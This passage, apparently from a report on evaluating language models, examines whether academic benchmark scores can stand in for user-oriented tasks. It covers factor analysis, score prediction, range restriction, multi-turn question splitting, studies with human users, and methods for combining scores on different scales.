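Here z_j is the score on a standard scale, f is the model's general ability, λ_j is the benchmark's loading (how strongly it depends on that ability), and e_j is everything specific to the benchmark, including chance error. The correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.88 give a correlation of 0.79.

Zhu's analysis works roughly as follows:

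1. Put all twelve benchmarks on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair.
3. Find the combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models, then the next such combination that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. The size of each is its eigenvalue, and the twelve eigenvalues add up to 12.
4. Repeat this with random numbers, and keep only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed 95% of the random ones.
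5. Check whether the economic benchmarks load mainly on a factor of their own.

The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random threshold of 1.79. The next was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this rule there is one general factor, and the economic benchmarks do not form a separate one. After removing the effect of release date, Zhu also forced the analysis to produce three factors. The economic benchmarks then loaded mainly on one of them, but so did AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. That factor is therefore hard to interpret as an ability specific to paid work.

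The benchmarks may measure more than one ability even though the analysis found only one factor. To pass the test, another factor would have had to account for as much variation as about one and a half benchmarks. If only one benchmark in the set measures some ability, such as tact, that ability can't form a factor, because a factor consists of variation that benchmarks share. It is included in e_j instead, along with chance error. With an average correlation of 0.79, about a fifth of the variation in a typical benchmark lies outside the general factor.

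### The effects of release date and model size

Two different abilities can correlate across models simply because developers have improved both over time. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

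*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined the effect of model size, using data from a public leaderboard of open models. The data covered 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between the parts was 0.64. Subtracting the score predicted from each model's size lowered it to 0.48. In a simple factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation the parts shared, and size accounted for almost half of the differences between models on that factor.

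Kearns then included model size in the factor analysis and transformed the scores to account for their flattening near the top and bottom of the scale. Two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the common variation, replaced the dominant one. However, transforming the scores without including size produced nearly the same result, so the transformation seems to have caused most of the change. The number of abilities a factor analysis finds can depend on such technical choices.

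In both studies, much of the correlation remained after the adjustment. Models of similar age or size seem to differ in general ability, but raw correlations exaggerate how closely one specific ability is related to another.

### Predicting one benchmark from the others

A leave-one-benchmark-out test asks a more practical question, which is how accurately the other benchmarks predict a score that the evaluator doesn't have. Zhu carried it out in these steps:

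1. Choose one economic benchmark as the target and remove it from the other eleven.
2. Divide the 96 configurations into five groups and set one group aside.
3. Using the remaining four groups, calculate three factors from the eleven benchmarks and fit a formula that predicts the target from those factors.
4. Predict the target scores of the group set aside, and compare them with the real scores.
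5. Repeat this for every group and every economic benchmark.
6. Do it all again with a plain average of the eleven benchmarks in place of the factors.

The plain average explained 77.1% of the variation in the economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. The three factors did better with linear formulas, which fitted best, but the plain average did better with two methods based on decision trees.

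Using several factors also made the academic benchmarks easier to predict. The twelve benchmarks therefore seem to contain more information than a single average does, although the extra information doesn't divide neatly into academic and economic abilities. Release date and model scale alone explained 45.9% of the variation in economic scores, so part of the predictions' accuracy comes from knowing roughly how old and how large a model is.

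The eleven predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks, so this test does not settle whether an evaluator can drop user-story tasks. To justify dropping all of them, the evaluator would need to show that academic benchmarks alone predict the economic scores. Zhu calls this the sharper test but did not run it.

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tried to predict missing scores on a larger scale. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23.3% of the possible scores. Their method starts from the overall average, adjusts for the model's strength and the benchmark's difficulty, and adds a correction based on two factors. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points. Two factors predicted the hidden scores better than one or three.

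One factor reflects general ability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. One of the five benchmarks with the weakest loadings tests safety. This fits the Llama 2 results, but a single benchmark is weak evidence. The other factor separates long-document and coding tests from tests of agentic search and competition mathematics.

The method also works for new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of each of 27 models from older models' results and a few of its own. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. However, they counted the known scores as predictions with no error, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

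They do not conclude that developers should abandon benchmarks whose scores can be predicted. Actually running such a benchmark can reveal a model's particular weaknesses, signs of contamination, and how the model performs on unfamiliar data.

### What a correlated test can still add

Two tests with a correlation of 0.8 share 64% of their variation. Whether the other 36% matters depends on what the evaluator wants to forecast. A test's incremental validity is how much it improves a forecast that already uses the other available scores.

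Suppose a team wants to predict the share of tenants who will send the letter that an assistant writes. Let r_A be the correlation of the academic score with that outcome, r_U the correlation of the user-story score with it, and r_AU the correlation between the two scores. The share of variation in the outcome that both scores explain together is

R² = (r_A² + r_U² − 2 × r_A × r_U × r_AU) / (1 − r_AU²).

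If the academic score's correlation with the outcome (r_A) is 0.6, it explains 36% of the variation in the outcome on its own. In this example, the academic and user-story scores have a correlation (r_AU) of 0.8. If the user-story score's correlation with the outcome (r_U) is 0.7, the two scores together explain 49%, so the user-story tasks add 13 percentage points. If r_U is 0.48, they add nothing. Because r_AU is 0.8 in both cases, the team can't tell from that correlation alone whether the user-story tasks are worth their cost, and also needs data on the outcome.

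Zhu predicted one benchmark from others, as did Zeng and Papailiopoulos, so they had no outcome of this kind. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, asked whether common-sense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks that require common sense. They tested 23 open models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The benchmarks included WinoGrande and HellaSwag. The eight other tasks included following a character's false belief, recognising an indirect request and judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible.

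Strong positive correlations were mostly limited to the false-belief and physical-event tasks. Some correlations with a test of implicature (what a speaker implies without stating it) were negative. When the researchers controlled for model size, family and scores on three tests of more general ability, no correlation remained statistically significant. On average, the three best models on a common-sense benchmark included at most about one of the three best on another task.

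The common-sense scores clearly improved predictions of false-belief and physical-event scores for model families that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. But cleaning up the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. WinoGrande's correlation with the false-belief task was 0.88, compared with 0.35 for a reworded version.

Some of the weak correlations may be due to noise. One task had only 31 items, so a model's score on it could have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and 23 models is a small sample for an analysis with so many controls. All the tasks were multiple-choice, so the study tests the case for dropping user-story tasks only indirectly. Still, if a common-sense benchmark often fails to identify the best models on other multiple-choice tests of common sense, an evaluator has little reason to trust it to identify the model that writes the best letters.

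### Correlations among similar models

Researchers usually calculate the correlation between the two kinds of test over a wide range of models, from small and old to large and new. A buyer typically chooses between a few leading assistants with similar scores. The correlation within that group is lower, an effect known as range restriction, because general ability varies much less among the leading assistants, but their particular strengths and weaknesses and the chance errors in their scores vary about as much as they do across the full range.

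Let r be the correlation over all models. Let u be the standard deviation of academic scores among the models being compared, divided by the standard deviation among all models. The correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

For r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, this gives 0.24 / √0.4176, or about 0.37. The formula assumes the two scores have a straight-line relationship, with equal scatter at every level. If the scores are also roughly normally distributed, the correlation can be converted into the chance that both tests rank two randomly chosen models in the same order.

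| Spread compared with all models (u) | Correlation | Chance that both tests agree on the order of two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 54% |

Tossing a coin would produce agreement 50% of the time, so a test that is very good at separating strong models from weak ones may help little in choosing among the strongest.

The predicted scores of Zeng and Papailiopoulos show the same pattern. The predictions ranked 83.8% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark, and 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. These figures imply that only a little more than half of the closer pairs were ranked correctly, though this estimate is rough because both percentages are medians across benchmarks.

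Zhu recommends that buyers compare models released at about the same time, since a ranking of models released months apart largely reflects their age. This represents the buyers' choice more fairly, but it also narrows the range of models compared. A low correlation between two tests across a few similar models is therefore weak evidence that the tests measure different abilities, because they might correlate strongly across a wider group.

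### Failures that every model shares

A correlation reflects only the differences between models. If every model loses 20 points on a test, the correlation with other tests stays exactly the same. In this invented example, one in five user requests leaves out an important fact, as the tenant's does:

| Model | Academic benchmark | Ordinary requests passed | Requests with missing facts passed | All requests passed |
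|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 5% | 45.0% |
| B | 75% | 68% | 5% | 55.4% |
| C | 90% | 81% | 5% | 65.8% |

The academic scores correlate perfectly with the overall pass rates, yet every model fails 95% of the requests with missing facts. An evaluator who dropped the user-story tasks because of that correlation would never discover this. A formula that correctly predicted the overall pass rates would not reveal it either, because averages don't show which requests failed.

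Something similar happened with the complaints in UXBench, which every model handled badly. A correlation depends only on differences between models, and the best and worst were only about nine points apart in the share of replies rated good. For a company deciding whether its assistant is ready to handle complaints, the low scores across all the models matter more than that gap.

### A cheaper substitute for GDPval

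A cheap test may be a better substitute for an expensive one if their content is more similar. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) built such tests for 43 of the 44 occupations in GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues based on professionals' own work. For each occupation, they had GPT-5-mini play a worker in an interview about where a chatbot could save time, and used the answers to generate 50 prompts. An LLM judge then compared ten models' responses with those of a reference model, o3-mini.

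Scores on the occupational tests had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupation. In most comparisons, the occupational tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, although Wan and colleagues note that only seven of nine results were statistically significant. They estimate that their prompts cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

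That is a large saving for a moderately good forecast. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about 0.9. Wan and colleagues also consider GDPval's data better, because its tasks can involve tools, web searches and several turns, and require finished work, such as a legal brief, where the cheaper prompts might require only the research behind it.

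The same study suggests that the source of the prompts can affect how models rank more than the type of work does. The researchers tested models on 20 work activities, once with prompts from real users and once with generated prompts, and the two sets of results had an average rank correlation of 0.67. The average was 0.86 between generated prompts for those 20 activities and generated prompts for 20 different ones. Noise may explain part of the difference, but a test made of generated prompts probably measures partly how well a model responds to generated prompts.

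### When a cheap test can replace a costly one

A cheap test is most useful for ruling out assistants that are far behind. Suppose a team has twelve candidates, and grading one assistant on 200 user-story tasks costs $4,000. If the team uses academic scores to narrow the list to four, it saves $32,000. It could also grade one of the eight rejected assistants, chosen at random. If that assistant does better on the user-story tasks than the four finalists, the academic scores were a poor filter.

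If each predicted score has a median error of 4.6 points, and the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, two assistants' predicted scores need to be about 16 points apart before the team can be 95% sure which is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured more large errors than a normal distribution would produce, so the safe gap is probably wider.

The team should also have evidence from models like those it is comparing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions were more accurate when the target benchmark had many known scores and correlated closely with at least one other benchmark. Predictions also improved when the data included many scores for the target model, other models with similar results, and recent releases. When they kept only the 20% of predictions they expected to be most reliable, the median error fell to 1.83 points. A newly written set of user-story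 tasks meets few of these conditions, because hardly any models have scores on it yet.

Even if scores on the two kinds of test correlate across different models, they may not correlate across versions of the same model. In the *Self-Instruct* experiment, for example, the academic score stopped improving long before the grades on user-oriented instructions did. A developer can still run the cheaper academic test on every version, but she should rerun the user-story tasks after any major change in training. Rerunning them matters even more if she trains the model to do well on the academic test, because the score on that test can then rise without any benefit to users.

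Academic scores can't replace user-story tasks when the team needs to know how often an assistant fails or whether it meets a fixed requirement. If no letter may contain an invented date, the team has to check letters the assistant writes. It may be able to automate part of that check, for example with a program that compares every date in a letter with the tenant's fact sheet. This would reduce the work of running the user-story task without replacing it with a different test.

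## Tests that turn benchmark questions into user tasks

Some researchers start with a benchmark question and make it more like something a user would ask. The stored answer still applies, so grading still takes little work. They have changed which questions the model gets, how it receives them, and who asks them.

One question from GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, can go through all three changes. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour for a fight with his sister, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

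### Choosing questions that resemble users' queries

Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, kept the wording of benchmark questions and changed only the selection. They wanted a set with the same mix of subjects as the questions people ask online, and built it in four steps:

1. An open model, Vicuna 33B, picked out about 20,000 possible user queries from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GPT-4 labelled them as real queries or not, and the team trained Vicuna on the labels. The trained model then found two million queries.
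2. GPT-4 Turbo removed sentences that weren't queries. The team kept the queries that needed only text as input and output.
3. A program converted the queries, and the questions in 18 public benchmarks, into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each query it chose the benchmark question with the most similar embedding, subject to a limit on the length of any accompanying passage.
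4. The matched questions, with their stored answers, formed a mixture of 4,000 items. The team also drew a harder set of 1,000 from it.

For a query q, the program picks the benchmark question b with the largest dot product e(q) · e(b), where e(q) and e(b) are the embeddings of q and b, scaled to length 1.

For the harder set, each question's difficulty score is the sum of the accuracies of all the models that answered it wrongly, so a strong model's mistake adds more than a weak model's. A question's chance of selection rises exponentially with this score, but the program rejects any question that would shift the mix of subjects too far.

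If someone on a web forum asks how long it takes to make enough snowballs for a children's party, the closest match might be Jay's question. That question would then enter the mixture unchanged.

Model rankings on MixEval's main set had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those on Chatbot Arena, and rankings on its harder set had a correlation of 0.96. A run took about 6% of the time and cost of running MMLU. Schmid puts the cost of a run at roughly $0.60 in *Evaluating Open LLMs with MixEval*. Ni and colleagues estimate that collecting enough votes to rate one model on Chatbot Arena would cost about $2,936, at five cents per vote.

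### Same topic, different purpose

A matched question may share a query's topic but not its purpose. The parent on the forum might want a plan for the party, while the answer to Jay's question is a number. Ni and colleagues reduced the embeddings to a two-dimensional map and found that position mainly reflected topic. No item in the 18 benchmarks requires writing a letter or a plan, so a request like the tenant's would have to match something else, perhaps a law question about leases. Nearly a third of the main set comes from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions.

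The high correlations don't resolve this objection, and even topic may explain little of them. GSM8K covers a narrow range of topics, yet its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.78. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions taken from Google searches, is much closer to the web queries in topic, but its correlation was only 0.37. Ni and colleagues suggest that difficulty also matters. Their matching did help, since their selection improved on random draws from the same benchmarks in the same proportions, but it may have helped partly by finding questions that separate strong models from weak ones.

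The models also ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and such a wide range raises correlations. The four best models on the harder set were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in that order. Chatbot Arena also put GPT-4o first but ranked the other three in reverse order. Only 10 rating points separated those three, so neither ranking was much help in choosing among them.

The method has not kept up with newer models. MixEval's team promised monthly updates on its code page to avoid contamination, but in January 2026 the newest model on its leaderboard was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89.9% on the main set, so better models could score only slightly higher. The team has since released MixEval-X, which SourcePulse's *MixEval by JinjieNi* describes as an "any-to-any" benchmark, meaning it covers more than text.

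Monthly updates would have given only partial protection against memorisation, because each new version draws on the same public benchmarks. A model that had memorised all 18 benchmarks would do well on every version. The reported overlap also implies that about a quarter of the questions in one version reappear in another.

### Splitting a question across a conversation

Jay's question arrives complete, whereas users often leave things out and add them later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how much this matters by splitting benchmark questions into pieces. The first piece always gives the general aim, and the pieces together contain the same information as the original. For Jay, they are:

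1. The user wants to know how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them, which took about three hours per 100 questions. They prepared 90 to 120 questions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents.

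GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per message, choosing whichever best fit the conversation. An assistant that asked how fast Jay works would probably get the third piece next. A program scored every attempt at an answer, and the conversation ended when an attempt was correct or the pieces ran out. The assistant got credit for its best attempt, which gave it an advantage over a model that was given the whole question and answered once.

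Splitting a question also rewords it. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a third version that gave the assistant all the reworded pieces in one message. A model that fails on this version has a problem with the wording rather than the conversation.

Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower when the question was split over several messages than when it was asked in its original form. With all the pieces in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording explained little of the loss. On the arithmetic problems, models averaged 87% with the original question, 86% with the pieces in one message and 60% with the pieces spread over several.

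The researchers identified several causes: models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, relied too much on their earlier answers and neglected information from the middle of the conversation. For instance, after four of Jay's pieces, an assistant may work out that 60 snowballs at 20 an hour take 3 hours. When the user then mentions the melting, the assistant needs to discard that answer but may try to adjust it instead.

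### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues ran each question ten times per model in each version and separated two kinds of loss. If S is the set of ten scores, each from 0 to 100, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S.

Aptitude is a model's performance in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. In the split version, average aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same question differed by about 50 points on average. The researchers conclude that most of the loss is in reliability.

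That conclusion depends partly on the definitions. Four of the six tasks are scored as either right or wrong. If an assistant solves Jay's problem in all ten runs when it sees the whole question, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves the split version in only two of ten runs, its aptitude is still 100 by the usual way of calculating percentiles, and its unreliability is 100. Its average score has fallen from 100 to 20, but none of that drop counts as lost aptitude. The result still shows that models could often solve the split problems, but a user who asks once can expect the average score rather than the 90th-percentile score that aptitude measures.

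Simple remedies helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original questions and 59.1 with the split ones. Repeating every piece in a final message raised the split score to 76.6, but in real use nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Warning the model that information might be spread over several messages improved scores by about 1%. Making its output less random didn't solve the problem, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

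Spreading a task over several messages doesn't always make the results worse. When the researchers had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, quality hardly changed. Each new sentence left the earlier translations valid, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes Jay's whole answer.

The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of ordinary conversations. They think it probably underestimates the problem, since their simulated user always eventually supplies all the information and never changes her mind. But a real user might give most of the facts at once, or object when the assistant ignores the melting, so the loss in ordinary use could be larger or smaller. All the tasks were in English, and none involved creative writing.

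### Repeats on newer models

The models originally tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the loss persists in newer ones. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had rerun the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* provides the code for repeating the experiment.

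*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 627 questions from the same six tasks. The table gives the average loss in points on a 100-point scale, so these figures are not directly comparable with the percentages above.

| Model | Points lost when the question was split |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

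Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete questions but didn't have the smallest loss, so a ranking on the original benchmark doesn't show which model handles conversation best. None of these models is among the strongest available in December 2026.

The same study tested whether models are misled by their own earlier replies. The researchers replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". In Jay's case, this would remove the premature answer of 3 hours. On tasks scored as right or wrong, 303 of 595 failed conversations now succeeded and 195 of 1,329 successful ones now failed, though some answers would have changed on a rerun anyway. The average score rose by 2.7 points, with a large gain on tool calls and a loss on code, where earlier drafts are presumably useful.

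Two other papers from 2026 propose different remedies. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* attributes the loss to a gap between what users express and what models understand, which it argues larger models alone won't close. It proposes a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* instead trains the assistant, partly by teaching it to hold back an answer until it has enough information. This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split questions from 44.7% to 71.7%. A separate rewriting model therefore seems unnecessary for this kind of test, though a model trained on split questions may improve less with real users, who add facts in less orderly ways.

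*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) shows why the control for rewording still matters. It tested systems that retrieve documents before answering, using the three versions of 750 questions that require several facts. For some systems, much of the loss appeared as soon as the question was reworded, before any conversation took place. An evaluator who compared only the original and split versions would have wrongly attributed that loss to the conversation.

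### Giving the question to a person

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave benchmark questions to people and let them write their own messages to the assistant, whereas in both of the changes above a program still controls what the assistant reads. It used 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and two models, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The main study recruited 650 people through Prolific and paid them $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer.

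Each person answered some questions alone and others with one of the models. Half the participants had to try each question themselves before consulting the model, while the rest could consult it immediately. The researchers also gave every question to each model 50 times without a person. In one version the model could reply only with an option's letter, and in another it could write freely.

Jay's question isn't in MMLU, but the same procedure would work for it. A participant would see the whole problem with four options, including 3 hours and 5 hours, and then ask the assistant in her own words. If she types only that someone makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, even an assistant with perfect arithmetic will answer 3 hours. She may then remember the melting and correct the result, or she may choose 3 hours.

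On the mathematics questions, GPT-4o alone did best, people alone did worst, and people using GPT-4o came in between. Llama alone was much weaker than GPT-4o, but people using Llama were no less accurate than Llama alone, because they sometimes caught its mistakes. As a result, the average gap between the two models shrank from 25 percentage points when the models worked alone to 9 when people used a model straight away, and 5 when people tried the question first. A buyer who looked only at the models' own scores would have overestimated how much the stronger one would help these users.

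Using a model helped people more often than it hurt them. Those who answered first on their own corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the model and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

Some of the difference between benchmark accuracy and user accuracy came from the answer format. A model's accuracy differed from that of people using it by 21 percentage points on average when it could reply only with a letter, and by 10 points when it could reply freely. A model restricted to one letter can't work through the problem before choosing an option, for example by writing out that eight snowballs melt each hour.

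Users' wording also mattered. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user repeats the question almost exactly, the model answers and the user accepts the answer. Chang and colleagues also examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. Often the user had asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out a number. In the medical trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, by contrast, more accuracy was lost after the models had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

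The participants received a small payment to answer assigned questions, so they may have cared less about the answers than people solving their own problems. Both models are also old. A newer model might prompt users for the missing number more often, which would bring the pair's accuracy closer to that of the model alone.

### Simulating the person

Chang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to imitate their participants. They used the conversations about 237 of the questions for training and kept the other 159 for testing. For each test question, the simulated user received the problem, wrote its own messages to the assistant and chose an answer. The researchers compared the simulated user's accuracy on each question with that of real people using the same assistant.

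| Method of prediction | Correlation, GPT-4o as assistant | Correlation, Llama as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Assistant alone, free reply | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulated user was a worse predictor than the assistant's own free replies, which need no simulation. It rarely reproduced human mistakes, so it overestimated how well people would do. Training corrected much of this, but for Llama the trained simulated user reached only 0.65, compared with 0.61 for free replies.

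Even with the trained version, accuracy on a question differed from people's accuracy by 15 to 17 percentage points on average. Part of this error is noise, since some questions had as few as five human answers. The test questions also came from the same study as the training questions, with the same participants, subjects and models. An evaluator who wants to simulate tenants would need to train on conversations with tenants and check the simulation against other conversations left out of the training.

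### Failures that still need an open-ended task

Selecting questions on subjects closer to what people ask about can show whether a model's knowledge and reasoning hold up there, but it reveals no new kind of failure. Splitting a question across several messages can reveal whether the assistant guesses too early, forgets facts or sticks to its first answer. Adding a person also shows whether the assistant can handle an incomplete or badly worded question, and whether its answer is clear enough to use. These failures are easy to count because the benchmark includes a reference answer for each question.

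But a stored answer can't represent everything a user wants. Suppose Jay's mother asks at two o'clock on a winter afternoon because she is planning a snowball fight that day. The correct answer, 5 hours, means the snowballs won't be ready until seven, after dark. A helpful assistant would point this out, and might suggest that a friend make another 20 an hour, cutting the time to under two hours. A program that checks for the number 5 gives no credit for this advice. A grader is also needed to judge the tone of a reply and whole tasks such as the tenant's letter.

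An evaluator can still use the method for an open-ended task. She could give one copy of the assistant the tenant's request and the full fact sheet, and another copy the same facts over several messages, with the dates of the phone calls last. A program could check whether both letters contain the dates, while people judge whether each is firm, polite and ready to send. If, over many pairs, the letters written from several messages are consistently worse, but letters written from the same messages combined into one are not, the assistant has trouble handling the conversation rather than writing letters.

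## Putting different scores on one scale

An evaluator who runs both kinds of test gets scores in different units. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of law questions correctly. On tasks like the tenant's letter, it meets 85% of the acceptance criteria, meets every criterion on 40% of the tasks, and has an Elo rating of 1,150. The average of these four numbers is about 341, which is meaningless.

Even the three percentages are not comparable, because accuracy is a share of questions, a rubric pass rate is a share of criteria, and an all-criteria pass rate is a share of whole tasks. In GDP.pdf, for example, models answer requests about long professional documents. Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark's 100 tasks five times each and grades the responses against 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task. If criteria passed or failed independently, a model that met 90% of them would meet all 13 on about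 25% of attempts, and a model that met 95% would do so on about 51%. The same improvement would add 5 points to the rubric pass rate and 26 to the all-criteria pass rate. In practice, one bad response often fails several criteria at once, which narrows the gap between the two scales.

Elo ratings have no natural zero or maximum. Adding 500 to every model's rating would not change any predicted win rate.

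### Min-max scaling, z-scores and ranks

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, studied composite indicators such as university league tables. They describe min-max scaling as the most common way to prepare scores for averaging. If X is a model's raw score on a test,

x = (X − min) / (max − min).

The minimum and maximum can be the limits of the test, such as 0 and 100, or the lowest and highest scores any model achieved. Averaging the results assumes that the whole range of one test is worth as much as the whole range of the other.

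A z-score measures how far a model is from the average, in standard deviations:

z = (X − mean) / standard deviation.

Standardizing scores assumes that one standard deviation matters equally on every test. It works less well when a few models score far from the rest. Ranks keep only the order of the models, so every step between neighbours counts equally, whether the gap is 0.1 points or 20.

The choice of scaling method can change which model ranks first. In this invented example, five models score from 88 to 92 on the academic half of an evaluation and from 30 to 70 on the user half.

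| Model | Academic half | User half | Plain average | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 30 | 61 | 0 |
| B | 88 | 70 | 79 | 0 |
| C | 89 | 40 | 64.5 | −0.71 |
| D | 90 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| E | 91 | 60 | 75.5 | 0.71 |

The plain average puts B 18 points ahead of A. With z-scores, A and B tie, and E comes first. A and B also tie with ranks and with min-max scaling based on the lowest and highest observed scores.

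A plain average makes one academic point worth one user point. Z-scores make one academic point worth ten user points, but only because these five models' scores are ten times as spread out on the user half. The four academic points could be important, since going from 88% to 92% removes a third of the wrong answers, and some of those might be wrong tax thresholds. They could also come from trivia that no user will ask about. The evaluator has to judge what a point on each half is worth, because no scaling formula can determine that.

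Z-scores also change when someone adds a model. If a sixth model scores 60 on the academic half and 50 on the user half, the academic scores become much more spread out, so A's four-point lead equals fewer standard deviations and B moves ahead of A. If the sixth model instead scores 90 and 0, A moves ahead of B. Ranks have a similar problem. Adding three models that score 90 and 20 gives A an average rank of 3 and B an average rank of 4.5.

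An evaluator can avoid these shifts by fixing the limits in advance. For example, she could count an academic score of 80 as 0 and 100 as 1, and leave the user half on its full range. One academic point then counts as much as five user points, and B leads by 0.55 to 0.45 however many models she adds later, although she still has to defend the choice of 80.

### Nominal and effective weight

Both halves of the plain average have a nominal weight of 50%, but the user half decides nearly everything. The effective weight of a component measures this influence:

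effective weight = cov(w × x, y) / var(y).

Here w is the nominal weight, x is the component's score, y is the composite score, and cov and var are the covariance and variance across models. The components' effective weights add up to 1.

In the table, the variance is 2 on the academic half and 200 on the user half. The correlation between the halves is −0.6, so their effective weights are −6% and 106%. The negative weight means that models with higher academic scores tended to have lower composite scores. If the two halves were uncorrelated, the weights would be 1% and 99%.

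Paruolo and colleagues argue that effective weights are not true shares of the variance because they can be negative. They prefer a measure that, for linear relationships, equals the squared correlation between a component and the composite. In the table, this measure is 0.28 for the academic half and 0.99 for the user half. But squaring removes the minus sign, so 0.28 looks like a modest contribution even though the academic half is negatively correlated with the composite. Reporting the plain correlation, −0.53, avoids this.

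When two components have equal nominal weights, converting them to z-scores makes their effective weights equal. With three or more, the effective weights also depend on the correlations between components. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who equally weights standardised scores for publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, publications have only about a third as much influence as teaching. A user-story test would lose influence in the same way if it were averaged with two closely correlated academic benchmarks.

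Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, propose a correction. They calculate the weights for the standardised scores as

v = R⁻¹W,

where R is the table of correlations between components and W lists the relative correlations that each component should have with the composite. In the example, this raises the user-story test's weight to 46% and lowers each academic benchmark's to 27%. The formula can also produce negative weights, so that a better score on one test lowers the composite. When Paruolo and colleagues allowed only non-negative weights, they found that real composites often could not reach their stated importance at all. A simpler solution is to average the academic benchmarks first, standardise that average, and then combine it with the standardised user-story score.

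### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. The research group Epoch AI uses it to combine benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. These two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

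| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

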